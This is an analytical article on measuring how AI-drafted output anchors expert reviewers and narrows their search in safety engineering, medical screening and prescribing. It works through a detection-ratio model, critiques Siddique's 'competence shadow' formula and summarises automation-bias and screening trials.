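# How to measure whether AI output anchors expert reviewers and shifts their attention

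## What AI output can change in an expert's review

In an expert review, a qualified person checks, completes or rates a piece of work. For example, a radiologist reads a scan, a programmer checks a colleague's code, or an engineer identifies ways a machine could hurt someone. Increasingly, the expert starts from an AI draft: a marked-up scan, a set of code comments or a filled-in hazard table. The draft can give the expert new and correct information, but it can also pull the expert's ratings towards its own or keep their attention on the items it already lists. To measure the draft's effect, a study has to separate its benefits from its harms. Safety engineering shows why this is difficult, because the finished document contains no sign of a hazard that nobody wrote down.

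### A robot with 20 hazards

*The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026), a theoretical paper on AI in safety engineering, uses the example of a company that builds humanoid robots for elder care. Before such a robot goes into anyone's home, engineers have to work out how it could cause injury, and they have several established methods for doing so. HAZOP (hazard and operability study) uses guide words such as "more" or "reverse" to find ways the system could depart from its design intent (International Electrotechnical Commission [IEC], *Hazard and operability studies (HAZOP studies)*). FMEA (failure modes and effects analysis) identifies how each item or process might fail to perform its function and what would follow (IEC, *Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA and FMECA)*, 2018). STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) also covers accidents in which every component works as specified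 but the interaction between them causes harm (Leveson and Thomas, *STPA Handbook*, 2018).

Suppose the robot has exactly 20 hazards and somebody knows them all. An AI system lists 13. An expert working alone finds 11 of those 13 and 6 of the 7 the AI missed, for a total of 17. These counts are invented, but the totals match the proportions in Siddique's illustration, 85% for the human and 65% for the AI. The expert finds about the same share of each group. Merging the two lists would give 19 of the 20 hazards, since the expert and the AI both missed one.

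How close a real review comes to 19 may depend on whether the expert sees the AI's output before or after making a judgement. In AI-first review, the expert sees the output before doing any analysis. Siddique calls this "Serial Dependency" and considers it the dominant pattern in practice. In independent-first review, the expert records a judgement before seeing the output. The robot expert would then have already written down 17 hazards when the AI's list arrives, and would lose one only by crossing it out. Stein (2026), in *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment*, a paper on nuclear safety review, recommends a recorded first assessment for safety-significant findings but accepts that requiring one everywhere would take too many resources.

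### Anchoring, automation bias and two kinds of error

Anchoring occurs when a value or answer seen earlier pulls a later judgement towards it. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described it in 1974, using anchors that were irrelevant to the question. An AI's estimate usually has some relevance, so an expert who moves towards a good estimate has learned something. Movement towards the estimate therefore shows influence, but researchers also need the right answer to tell whether that influence is harmful.

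Automation bias is the use of automated output in place of one's own search and checking. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017) uses the standard definition, a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing", and reports an experiment that shows the two errors it produces. Medical students prescribed drugs in a simulated system that sometimes raised alerts. An omission error is missing something because the AI did not flag it, as when a student overlooked a dangerous prescription because no alert appeared. A commission error is accepting something wrong because the AI said it, as when a student withheld a safe medicine because of a false alert.

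It is hard to show that a change happened "because" of the AI, as these definitions require. If the robot expert reads the AI's list and then overlooks four of the seven hazards missing from it, the AI did not cause all four misses, because the same expert would have overlooked one working alone. A count of misses with the AI therefore means little until it is compared with a count without the AI.

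### A rating, a search and a finding

An AI draft can alter a review in at least three places, and each leaves different evidence behind.

AI output can change how severe an expert rates a hazard. Siddique gives the example of an unexpected arm motion, which is low-severity in a supervised assembly cell but critical in the home of a user with dementia who may not respond to a warning. If the AI's table rates it "low", an engineer who would have written "critical" might settle on "medium". The hazard would still be in the report, so a count of hazards found would show no change. To measure the shift, a study needs the engineer's unaided rating, the AI's rating and the final rating. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) collected these three values in pathology in *Stuck on Suggestions*. They asked 28 trained experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, then again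 two weeks later with an AI's estimate in view.

AI output can narrow an expert's search for problems. Stein uses the term "hypothesis narrowing" for people's tendency to look less widely for alternatives once an automated system has framed the likely issue. An engineer who has just read an AI's list of a dozen motor faults and collisions will readily think of another collision, but may never consider that a user could misunderstand the robot's speech. Because the engineer never had that thought, there is no earlier answer to compare, so evidence of narrowing has to come from what similar engineers find without the list.

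An expert can also drop a finding after making it. The engineer thinks of the misunderstood speech, notices that the AI's table has nothing like it, decides the worry is far-fetched and leaves it out. The final report then looks exactly as it would if the engineer's search had narrowed and the problem had never come to mind. Only notes, drafts or a recording of the session could tell the two cases apart. Holding back the AI's table protects the search, but the engineer can still delete a finding after seeing the table.

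### Gain, loss and the detection ratio

However the draft does its work, a simple piece of bookkeeping governs the total. Every real hazard is either on the AI's list or missing from it, so:

change in hazards found = gain on the items the AI found − loss on the items it missed

This is an identity, so it doesn't depend on any assumptions about psychology. Suppose the robot expert now reads the AI's output before reviewing, keeps all 13 hazards the AI listed, and finds 3 of the other 7.

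| Hazards | Expert alone | Expert with the AI's list | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the AI's list (13) | 11 | 13 | +2 |
| Missing from the AI's list (7) | 6 | 3 | −3 |
| All (20) | 17 | 16 | −1 |

The expert has gained two hazards, lost three, and handed in a slightly worse report than an unaided one.

The detection ratio, r, describes the second row. Among the items the AI missed, it is the share experts find with AI output in view, divided by the share they find unaided:

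r = (3/7) ÷ (6/7) = 0.5

When r = 1, the expert searches beyond the list as well as they would without it. When r = 0, they find nothing beyond the list, so the report contains only the AI's 13. The value of r can exceed 1, for instance if the expert uses time saved by the list to look elsewhere.

The expert alone finds 6 of the hazards the AI missed, so the loss is 6 × (1 − r) and the net change is 2 − 6 × (1 − r). The net change is zero at r = 2/3, which means the expert must still find four of those six hazards to break even. In general, the break-even value of r is 1 − g/n, where g is the gain and n is the number of AI-missed items the expert finds unaided.

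This expert can gain at most 2 hazards, because they would have found 11 of the AI's 13 alone. If the expert wrongly strikes out one correct AI entry, the gain falls to 1 and the break-even ratio rises to 5/6. A novice who finds only 9 hazards alone, 6 on the AI's list and 3 off it, can gain up to 7 and lose at most 3. By accepting the whole list, the novice comes out ahead even at r = 0. Better unaided reviewers have less to gain from an AI draft and more to lose, so results from novices transfer badly to experts, even if both have the same r.

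The identity counts only real hazards and weights them equally, so it leaves out two other errors, false entries that the expert accepts from the AI and wrong severity ratings. When a study scores r from final reports, r also combines the effects of narrowed searches and dropped findings. If the expert's notes showed five of the seven hazards but the report included only three, the r of 0.5 would be the product of 5/6 for the search and 3/5 for the findings kept in the report.

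With six hazards in the denominator, one more or one fewer in the numerator shifts r by 0.17, so a single expert's ratio means very little. The same expert also can't review the same robot twice with a fresh mind. Studies therefore have to compare groups of people, give each person different cases with and without the AI, or leave a gap between reviews in the hope that memory fades.

### How overall accuracy can rise while r falls

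Skitka's *Automation* reports an experiment for NASA in which 80 undergraduates flew simulated flights, tracking a target and responding to gauges and map markers. Half had a monitoring aid that announced events and gave instructions for responding. Of 100 events, the aid was right on 88, gave no prompt on 6 and was wrong on 6. Participants knew that the aid could fail and that their gauges were always accurate.

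On the 88 events with a correct prompt, the aided group averaged 83.03 correct responses and the unaided group 71.85, a gain of about 11. On the six silent events, the aided group missed an average of 2.44 and the unaided group 0.18, which puts r at about 0.61. On the six events with a wrong prompt, the aided group followed the aid an average of 3.92 times, and the totals imply a loss of nearly four correct responses. Overall, the aided group averaged 88.67 correct responses out of 100 and the unaided group 83.68, a net gain of about five. The overall scores alone would show that the aid helped, but not that it made reviewers less accurate on the silent and wrong-prompt events.

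The total rose because correct prompts outnumbered silences by almost fifteen to one. Each correct prompt raised the chance of a right response by about 13 percentage points, while each silence lowered the chance of noticing the event by about 38, so one silence offset about three correct prompts. For the robot, the AI had 13 hits and 7 misses, a ratio of less than two to one. At Skitka's per-event rates, that mix would produce a net loss, even before counting any wrong prompts. The rates might change, though, because people who see an aid fail a third of the time may well start checking more.

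In Lyell and colleagues' prescribing experiment, by contrast, correct alerts helped more than missing ones hurt. Students missed 49.1% of the dangerous prescriptions unaided, 8.3% when a correct alert appeared, and 77.8% when the system failed to flag the danger and raised a false alert about another drug instead. A correct alert lowered the miss rate by 41 percentage points, and a missing one raised it by 29. On those figures, alerts would reduce the total number missed if they caught more than roughly four in ten of the dangerous prescriptions. The students had so much to gain because they missed about half the errors unaided, which puts them in the same position as the novice in the robot example.

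Ratings can show the same pattern. In a study by Rosbach and colleagues, pathologists estimated tumour-cell percentages more accurately on average when they had the AI's estimates. But in about 7% of the aided assessments, a pathologist's estimate moved from the correct side of a clinical threshold to the wrong side after they saw an incorrect AI value.

An overall accuracy figure therefore applies only to one AI, with one rate of misses, used by reviewers of one skill level. Researchers at Ohio State University propose that safety-critical fields should, at a minimum, test people together with AI across the full range from strong to weak AI performance. Reporting the gain and the loss separately goes further, because readers can then calculate the total for a different mix.

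There are four views on how large the loss is in expert work. One is that AI-first review loses far more than it seems to, and Siddique's model expresses this view using assumed values. The others are that an imperfect AI still adds protection, that experts often give AI too little weight, and that the size of the effect depends on the workflow. The disagreements are about how far ratings move, whether experts find less where the AI omits something or is wrong, and whether anyone can measure framing, attention and self-doubt separately. Two harder questions underlie these disagreements. One is how to count missed hazards when no complete list exists, and the other is whether estimates from experiments would hold in real safety engineering.

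## The view that AI-first review loses far more than it seems to

Siddique and Stein both hold that reviewers who start from an AI draft lose much more than their finished documents show. In a March 2026 paper, Siddique calls this loss a "competence shadow", meaning that an AI-generated analysis narrows what an engineer goes on to consider, and expresses it as a formula. Stein, who directs nuclear energy innovation at the Breakthrough Institute, a think tank, made a case without equations in July 2026 about the people who review nuclear safety documents, often over months or years.

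### How a correct list can do damage

Existing standards for software tools, as Siddique reads them, treat an output as right or wrong and judge tools by whether a person would catch the wrong ones. Siddique thinks this leaves out the most dangerous case. Suppose all 13 hazards on the AI's list for the care robot are real. The tool passes because there is no error to catch, but the list may keep the engineer from thinking of the other seven. An outside assessor can't see the problem either, because an FMEA table built through thorough human reasoning may look identical to one made of AI entries that nobody looked beyond.

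The loss can grow because it is invisible. An AI finishes a first pass in minutes, so a manager can reasonably shorten the schedule. When the next report looks no worse, the manager shortens the schedule again. Siddique also argues that engineers can't resist the AI's framing through willpower. If so, telling reviewers to stay alert would achieve little, and a company would have to change the order of the work.

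### The four mechanisms

Siddique describes four ways AI-first review reduces what an engineer finds beyond the AI's list and gives each a number between 0 and 1, where 1 means no loss.

The first is framing, which narrows the engineer's search. Siddique assumes the engineer can still think of 80% of the relevant kinds of problem, so the framing parameter is 0.8. The second is attention. Checking the AI's entries takes effort that would otherwise go into looking for new hazards. Siddique assumes checking takes 70% of the effort, which leaves an attention parameter of 0.3.

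Siddique's third mechanism, "confidence asymmetry", is the self-doubt that leads an engineer to drop a finding the AI didn't list. The retention parameter is 0.7, so engineers drop three in ten of these findings. The last mechanism is the shortened schedule. If a manager cuts an analysis from 40 hours to 24, the time parameter is 0.6.

### From four numbers to 0.68

The formula follows a single real hazard through the review. Call the share of hazards the AI finds "AI skill", and the share an unaided engineer finds "human skill". If the AI lists the hazard, Siddique assumes that the engineer keeps it. If the AI misses it, the engineer still has a chance of finding it, but all four parameters reduce that chance:

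quality = AI skill + (1 − AI skill) × framing × attention × retention × time × human skill

With human skill at 0.85 and AI skill at 0.65, the steps are:

- The four parameters multiply to 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.10.
- The engineer's chance of finding a hazard the AI missed falls from 0.85 to 0.086.
- Quality is 0.65 + 0.35 × 0.086 = 0.68.

For the robot, this means that the AI and engineer together find an average of 13.6 of the 20 hazards. The AI finds 13, and the engineer adds about 0.6. Working unaided, the same engineer would find about six of the seven hazards the AI missed. The product of the four parameters is the detection ratio r from the previous section, so r is 0.10 in Siddique's example. The overall detection rate is 68%, which is 17 percentage points, or 20%, lower than the unaided engineer's.

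Siddique says these values are illustrative and "not empirically measured in safety engineering workflows". They are meant to represent a moderate effect, in line with research on automation bias. Siddique calls for controlled studies of safety engineers doing hazard analyses under different working arrangements. Researchers would measure how the engineers divide their effort, which findings they keep and what they discover independently.

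The assumed value for attention accounts for 17 of the 27 points of lost quality. In Siddique's breakdown, quality falls from 0.95 without any of the four losses to 0.89 after framing, 0.72 after attention, 0.70 after retention and 0.68 after time. With attention at 1 and the other three values unchanged, quality would be 0.75. The best way to start checking the 0.68 is to find out how reviewers actually split their effort.

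### Four ways to arrange the work

Siddique compares AI-first review with three alternatives.

| Siddique's name | How the work runs | Quality in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Serial Dependency | The AI drafts the analysis and an engineer checks it | 0.68 |
| Independent Analysis | Engineers and the AI work separately, and the team combines the results | 0.88 |
| Tool Augmentation | Engineers do the safety reasoning and the AI does auxiliary work, such as documentation | 0.84 |
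| Human-Initiated Exploration | An engineer completes an analysis, then the AI looks for gaps | 0.90 |

Serial Dependency is AI-first review, while Independent Analysis and Human-Initiated Exploration are both forms of independent-first review.

Siddique gives each alternative its own formula and assumed values. In Human-Initiated Exploration, the engineer finds 0.85 of the hazards and the AI can find some of the remaining 0.15. The AI's skill is 0.65, but Siddique reduces it by 30% because the AI will partly follow the engineer's way of breaking down the system, and by a further 30% because the engineer will reject some good suggestions. The AI therefore adds about 0.05. Tool Augmentation doesn't increase the number of hazards found, and reduces it slightly when safety reasoning leaks into the auxiliary tasks, but Siddique assumes it saves 30% of the time spent on those tasks.

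### Problems with the model

Siddique presents the 0.68 as a consequence of a theorem. The algebra is sound, but before the theorem, Siddique defines the combined effect of framing, attention and retention as their product, then multiplies by the time parameter. No data shows that the losses combine this way, and they could easily overlap. For example, an engineer might stop exploring because the schedule is short, and the attention and time parameters would then count the same lost hours twice.

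The paper's abstract also claims that multiplication makes the damage far worse than an additive estimate would show. If an additive estimate means summing the four separate losses, the opposite is true, because compounding fractional losses never gives a larger total than adding them. The losses of 0.2, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.4 add up to 1.6, which is more than all of the engineer's original ability. Multiplying the fractions that remain after each loss leaves the engineer with 10% of that ability, a loss of 90%.

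Siddique's claim that the general conclusion is true for a wide range of values holds up better. With all four parameters at 0.9, a mild loss from each, quality is 0.845, slightly below the unaided 0.85. But the conclusion depends on the AI being weaker than the engineer, so the assumed AI skill of 0.65 matters as much as the other assumptions. Once AI skill reaches human skill, the formula can't show a loss for any values of the four parameters, because the engineer keeps everything the AI found.

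The paper uses the same formula to work out how good an AI must be before AI-first review stops doing harm. Writing m for the product of the four parameters, the condition is:

AI skill ≥ human skill × (1 − m) ÷ (1 − m × human skill)

With m at 0.10 and human skill at 0.85, the threshold for AI skill is 0.84. The paper prints 0.74, which can't be right, because an AI with a skill of 0.74 would give a quality of 0.76, nine points below the unaided engineer. The correction strengthens Siddique's argument, since on these values AI-first review helps only when the AI is almost as good as the expert.

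A different problem makes the estimate too pessimistic. The attention parameter is the effort left for looking beyond the AI's list as a share of *all* the unaided engineer's effort, much of which goes to hazards the AI would have listed. If effort is proportional to the number of hazards, the unaided engineer spends only 35% of it on the ones the AI misses. Siddique's AI-first reviewer has 30% left for those, or 86% as much. Using 0.86 in place of 0.3 raises quality from 0.68 to about 0.74. Nobody can aim a search at unknown hazards that precisely, so the proper correction is probably smaller, but 0.3 looks too low even if reviewers do spend 70% of their effort on checking.

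The headline comparison between 0.68 and 0.88 also sets one reviewer in AI-first review against three in Independent Analysis. With equal numbers, Siddique's formulas give:

| | One reviewer | Three reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| AI-first review | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| Independent Analysis | 0.84 | 0.88 |
| Gap | 0.16 | 0.15 |

AI-first review is still well behind, but by 15 or 16 points rather than 20. The 0.73 may be too high, because the formula treats the three reviewers as independent even though they all read the same AI list.

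The score of 0.84 for a single reviewer in Independent Analysis is impossible, because one engineer working alone scores 0.85 and adding the AI's list can't remove anything the engineer found. The error arises because Siddique deducts 0.12 from the Independent Analysis score for blind spots that the engineers and the AI share, but doesn't make this deduction from the AI-first score or the unaided engineer's 0.85. If the misses were independent throughout, one engineer and one AI working separately would find 0.95 of the hazards, and the gap with AI-first review would widen to 27 points. The mistakes therefore don't all favour the paper's conclusion, but they leave the size of the advantage unknown.

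Siddique also favours Human-Initiated Exploration by assuming that the engineer keeps every finding after the AI's list arrives. If self-doubt makes an AI-first reviewer drop 30% of the findings that the AI lacks, it could presumably do the same to someone who wrote them down an hour earlier. Applying the same 0.7 factor here cuts quality from 0.90 to about 0.81, below the unaided engineer's. Writing findings down may well make people more willing to defend them, but this needs testing.

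Finally, the formula leaves out false alarms, so an AI that listed every conceivable problem would score close to 1. Siddique deducts 70% of the engineer's effort for checking entries, but doesn't count the removal of false ones as a benefit. A fair comparison would have to include false alarms, especially since a long list of false hazards can take engineering time away from the real ones.

### Stein on slow, document-heavy review

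Stein's central question is whether anyone will catch the AI's errors. Researchers have mostly studied automation bias where people must act quickly, such as in cockpits and hospital wards. Nuclear review is slow, and Stein accepts that this helps. Several layers of staff also look at the same submission, and reviewers have to justify their conclusions in writing.

But slowness brings other risks. Reviewers who see an AI get things right for months may start to assume that nothing is wrong when it flags nothing. The submissions are too long and technical for anyone to take in fully, so reviewers are strongly tempted to let the AI check that everything is there. Staff who no longer do routine checks may lose the skill they need to notice when one is done badly. And with several layers of review, each person can assume that somebody else has checked the AI. On this last point, Stein cites an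 experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000), who found that teams did no better than individuals at responding to irregularities that the automation hadn't flagged. Written justifications protect the review only if people write them, because a record that repeats the AI's reasoning involves little actual review.

Stein uses the American Patriot missile system as an example of how an organisation can weaken human checking. In two incidents in 2003, operators fired on friendly aircraft that the system had classified as threats, killing three people. An analysis attributed the incidents to unwarranted trust in the classifications, and traced that trust to training and organisational culture as well as to the crews. The case shows that trained people can defer to a machine with fatal results, but not how often they do, because there is no comparison with crews working without the system.

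Stein worries most about AI that is usually right. In Stein's example, an aid that is 95% accurate may cause its worst failures once reviewers have learned that checking is rarely worthwhile. Siddique's formula can't represent this because its other parameters stay fixed as AI skill rises. In the formula, an AI with a skill of 0.95 always produces a quality of at least 0.95, which beats the engineer's 0.85 even if nobody looks beyond the AI's list. For Stein's aid to be a net danger, the hazards in the 5% it misses would have to be worse than average. That is quite possible, since the AI and the standard checklists may both leave out unusual hazards, but a count that weights all hazards equally wouldn't show it.

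The two also differ on timing. Siddique guesses that the effect is strong when the tool is new, weakens as engineers learn to compensate, and may return later as complacency. Stein expects reliance to grow with experience. A one-day experiment with a new tool would therefore overstate the effect on an experienced team if Siddique is right, and understate it if Stein is right. Stein acknowledges that there is little direct evidence from nuclear regulators, who have not yet deployed AI widely, and calls the paper's contribution anticipatory.

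### What the supporting studies measured

Stein therefore relies mainly on medicine. The broadest figure comes from studies in which clinicians gave an answer, consulted a computer system and then answered again. Stein reports that they replaced a correct answer with an incorrect one at a rate of 6 to 11%. The meaning of this rate depends on whether it is a percentage of all cases or only of those the clinicians first got right. *Automated Contouring and Planning in Radiation Therapy*, an article on software for planning cancer treatment, describes a study in which clinicians abandoned their own correct decision in 6% of all cases. If they had first been right in half of the cases, they would have given up 12% of their correct answers.

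The three works that Stein cites for the range date from 1999, 2005 and 2012. The 2005 study, by Westbrook and colleagues, was about online information retrieval, which is quite different from an AI that proposes an answer. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis, decision switching* reports a newer comparison, in which participants interpreted radiographic images before and after seeing an AI's heatmap and its yes-or-no decision. When the AI was correct, their accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points. When it was incorrect, accuracy fell by 4.8 points overall and by 9.6 among students. These decreases are net, so people abandoned a right answer in at least that share of readings.

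Studies of this kind come closest to measuring the retention parameter, because each person had an answer before seeing the computer's. They still aren't an exact match, because the computer gave a competing answer, whereas a hazard list only omits something. If we take the figures at face value, a loss of around 10% would put retention at 0.9 instead of 0.7. That would raise Siddique's 0.68 only to 0.69, because the assumed loss of attention already accounts for so much of the total loss.

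The largest loss in Stein's paper comes from *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour and colleagues, 2023), a randomised trial in which clinicians in 13 US states diagnosed patients from written case vignettes. In Stein's account, an accurate AI raised diagnostic accuracy by 2.9 to 4.4 percentage points, and a systematically biased one lowered it by 11.3 points. When the biased AI came with explanations, accuracy was still 9.1 points below the baseline, and the difference between the two biased versions was not statistically significant. Stein calls the harm more than three times the benefit, but the ratio is between 2.6 and 3.9, depending on which end of the benefit range one uses.

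The trial is good evidence that experts will follow a bad recommendation, and that an explanation may not prevent this. It is weaker evidence of how an ordinary AI affects a review, because the researchers deliberately biased this one. On these figures, the biased AI would cancel out the other AI's benefit if it handled between a fifth and just over a quarter of the cases. Stein also cites an experiment by Tsai and colleagues (2003) on reading electrocardiograms, in which falsified computer output lowered residents' accuracy from 57% to 48%. Both experiments tested commission errors. Siddique's formula is about omission errors, where the AI's list is correct but incomplete, and showing people a wrong diagnosis can't measure how much less they search when the AI reports nothing.

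Experience offers some protection against wrong suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, singles out a study by Dratsch and colleagues as the clearest experimental estimate of automation bias. When a purported AI suggested the wrong category for a mammogram, very experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%, and inexperienced readers' from 79.7% to 19.8%. The system was simulated, and it gave wrong suggestions in 12 of the 40 test cases. Even so, the drop of nearly 37 points among the most experienced readers suggests that expertise alone is not enough protection.

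Stein reports benefits too. In *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial*, Goh and colleagues (2025) showed each of 50 physicians a video of an actor with chest pain, either a white man or a Black woman. According to Stein, help from GPT-4 raised accuracy from 47% to 65% in one group and from 63% to 80% in the other. But the researchers compared the physicians' answers before and after GPT-4's help, so this was a gain from independent-first review. We can't tell from it how the same physicians would have done if they had seen GPT-4's answer first.

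A flight-simulator study gives some support to Siddique's claim that people can't simply decide to resist. The pilots in Mosier and colleagues (1998) had said beforehand that they wouldn't shut down an engine because of a false automated alert, but Stein reports that they complied with one in the simulator. Engineers' own answers about whether an AI draft influences them therefore deserve little weight.

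Siddique also relies on *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2023), in which Dell'Acqua, McFowland, Mollick and colleagues studied 758 management consultants and gave some of them access to GPT-4. On 18 tasks that suited the AI, consultants who used it were about 25% faster and produced better work. On a task the researchers chose because it was beyond the AI's abilities, consultants with AI were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the correct answer than those without it.

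Siddique takes this to show that the effect depends entirely on how people use the tool. But the experiment mainly compared kinds of task, and it did not compare AI-first with independent-first review. The result is still a serious warning about skilled people using AI for work it can't do. However, the researchers scored the consultants' final answers, and a wrong answer could come from narrowing the search, spending too little time on it, dropping a good idea or simply accepting what GPT-4 wrote. The clinical studies have the same limitation, so none of them provides a value for any of Siddique's four parameters.

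## The view that an imperfect AI still adds protection

Siddique's engineer does worse with an AI's hazard list than without one. Radpour (2026), in *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*, considers a similar AI, which misses about a third of hazards, and concludes that it would make a laboratory safer. Radpour was responding to LabSafety Bench, a test of how well AI models recognise hazards in scientific laboratories. Its creators judged current models unsafe to deploy because none passed 70% accuracy at identifying hazards. Radpour objects that a laboratory already has people looking for hazards, so the relevant measure is how many hazards both the people and the AI miss.

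### Two chances to catch each hazard

Suppose a researcher detects 80% of the hazards in a laboratory and an AI detects 70%. The researcher misses 20%, and the AI misses 30% of those, so both miss 0.2 × 0.3 = 6%. Together they detect 94%. Even an AI that detects only 60% would raise the total to 92%.

Safety engineers often picture safeguards as slices of Swiss cheese. Each slice has holes, and an accident happens only when the holes line up. Radpour expects the holes to fall in different places because people and machines fail for different reasons. People get tired, miss something obvious while concentrating hard on one task, or grow used to a risky shortcut. A language model doesn't tire in the same way, so it may catch what a tired person overlooks.

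Radpour's example of a night-shift worker who notices only half of the hazards is particularly strong. Radpour calculates that an AI that detects 70% of hazards raises the total to 85%. But this worker, like the novice in the robot example, would gain even by copying out the AI's list.

### The same equation with a different r

Radpour's calculation and Siddique's formula are both versions of one equation:

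share found = AI skill + (1 − AI skill) × r × human skill

Radpour implicitly sets r to 1, while Siddique's assumed values make it about 0.10. If we put Siddique's value into Radpour's example, the total falls from 94% to 72%, and the researcher would do better alone.

For the robot, r = 1 gives 19 hazards and r = 0.10 gives 13.6, and the break-even value of r is 0.67. Neither author measured r. A study that measured r could show whether the list helps or harms without first separating the losses due to framing, attention and self-doubt.

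The break-even value depends on how much better the expert is than the AI:

break-even r = (human skill − AI skill) ÷ (human skill × (1 − AI skill))

For Radpour's researcher at 80% and AI at 70%, it is only 0.42.

Radpour and Siddique may also have different working arrangements in mind. Radpour thinks AI works best as an audit running alongside the person's own check, which is closer to the independent-first review that Siddique also expects to work well. They disagree more sharply about how much protection remains when the engineer reads the AI's list first.

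### What the screening trials found

Radpour cites cohort studies in which AI support cut diagnostic errors from 22% to 12%. Randomised trials give firmer evidence. Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report the final results of MASAI, a randomised trial with follow-up that included 105,934 women in Swedish breast screening. In one group, AI assigned each scan to one or two radiologists and marked suspicious areas for them. In the other, two radiologists read every scan without AI.

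| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Interval cancers are those that doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. Sensitivity is the share of cancers that screening caught, and specificity is the share of women without cancer whom it cleared. The detection rates in the first row come from an earlier analysis of the trial, which *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises. Radiologists using AI also had 44% less reading to do.

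These are good results, but they show less about missed cancers than the rise in sensitivity suggests. Per 1,000 women, the AI group had 1.4 more cancers found at screening but only 0.2 fewer interval cancers. Many of the extra cancers may have been caught at the next screening round anyway, or never have caused harm. The trial did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* reports a 12% reduction in interval cancers, but the confidence interval runs from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase. The trial gives good reason to think that AI did not cause a large rise in missed cancers, but weaker reason to think it reduced them.

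We also can't estimate r from MASAI. The groups differed both in whether the radiologists had AI and in how many of them read each scan. Also, as in Skitka's flight simulator study, an overall gain could hide a loss where the AI marked nothing.

Two colonoscopy trials in *Augmentation or erosion?* have the same limitation, but they show that experts can do better when they see AI output during a search. In Siddique's example, seeing the output makes the result worse. In one trial, with 685 patients, software marked possible growths during the examination. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 54.8% of patients with the software and 40.4% without it. In the other trial, with 1,058 patients, the rates were 29.1% with the software and 20.3% without it.

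It is uncertain how far these gains extend. According to the systematic review *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, the evidence for increased cancer detection comes from a single randomised trial of one AI system in one country. England launched a much larger trial in November 2026, which will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026). Hazard analysis may also be more like open-ended diagnosis than like spotting a mark on a scan. *Augmentation or erosion?* reviewed only one randomised trial of open-ended diagnosis, and that trial found no gain.

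A German study, *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* (Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues, 2026), comes closer to Radpour's idea of an independent audit. Two radiologists read the scans of 15,356 women without seeing the AI's results. They found 105 of the cancers that were eventually confirmed. The AI found 10 more but missed 13 that the radiologists had caught. To find those 10 cancers, the screening unit recalled another 149 women, or about 15 per cancer, compared with fewer than 7 for the radiologists alone. Radpour regards false alarms as friction and missed hazards as catastrophes, but enough false alarms can use up the time that people need for their own search.

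The German results include only cancers that at least one radiologist or the AI flagged, so they don't show how often both radiologists and the AI missed the same cancer. That rate matters a great deal for Radpour's 94%.

### Hazards that are hard for both

Multiplying 0.2 by 0.3 is valid only if the AI catches what the researcher misses as often as it catches everything else. In mammography, AI is less likely to catch the cancers that radiologists miss than the ones they find. *Enhancing Early Detection of Contralateral Breast Cancer in Breast Cancer Survivors* (Jung, Kim and colleagues, 2026) ran an AI on mammograms from 454 women with confirmed cancer and compared its results with the radiologists' original reports.

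| | Radiologists found it | Radiologists missed it |
|---|---|---|
| AI found it | 205 | 66 |
| AI missed it | 38 | 145 |

The AI and the radiologists both missed 145 cancers, compared with the roughly 85 expected if their misses had been unrelated. The AI found 60% of all the cancers but only 31% of those the radiologists had missed. Some of the 145 may have been invisible on a mammogram, since doctors found many of the missed cancers with ultrasound or other methods. A safety team could face a similar limit if neither the design documents nor past accident reports contained any hint of a hazard.

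In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in mammograms from 115,973 women in the UK. Their AI flagged 91.3% of the cancers found at screening. It flagged only 25.0% of the interval cancers, which screening had not detected, but that is still useful. When the researchers simulated replacing the second human reader with the AI, the human-AI pair caught 231 cancers that two human readers had missed and missed 40 that the two humans had caught.

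Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, explain why such misses overlap. They adapted a method from research on software diversity, where engineers run separately developed programs in the hope that they won't all fail on the same input. Some inputs are harder than others, though, so programs can fail together even if their developers never spoke. For a radiologist and a computer that examine each scan separately, the calculation is:

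chance both miss = computer's miss rate × radiologist's miss rate + covariance

The covariance measures how much the radiologist's and the computer's chances of a miss rise and fall together from case to case. It is zero when the two chances are unrelated, positive when the same cases are hard for both, and negative when the computer does better on the cases the radiologist finds harder.

Suppose that in the robot example some hazards are harder for both the engineer and the AI to find, but each one's overall skill stays the same. The unaided engineer finds 92% of the 13 hazards on the AI's list (about 12) and 72% of the 7 it misses (about 5), which still makes 17. If their misses were unrelated, about one hazard would be missed by both. The covariance between their misses adds almost one more, so even perfect cooperation finds 18 hazards instead of 19.

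| | Misses unrelated | AI-missed hazards harder for the engineer |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer alone | 17 | 17 |
| With the AI's list, r = 1 | 19 | 18 |
| With the AI's list, r = 0.67 | 17 | 16.4 |
| With the AI's list, r = 0.10 | 13.6 | 13.5 |
| Break-even r | 0.67 | 0.79 |

The break-even value rises because the list now adds only one hazard that the engineer would have missed. To match the unaided total, the engineer must still find four hazards beyond the list, but there are now only five that the engineer could find, down from six. Shared difficulty therefore makes AI-first review riskier even if r doesn't change.

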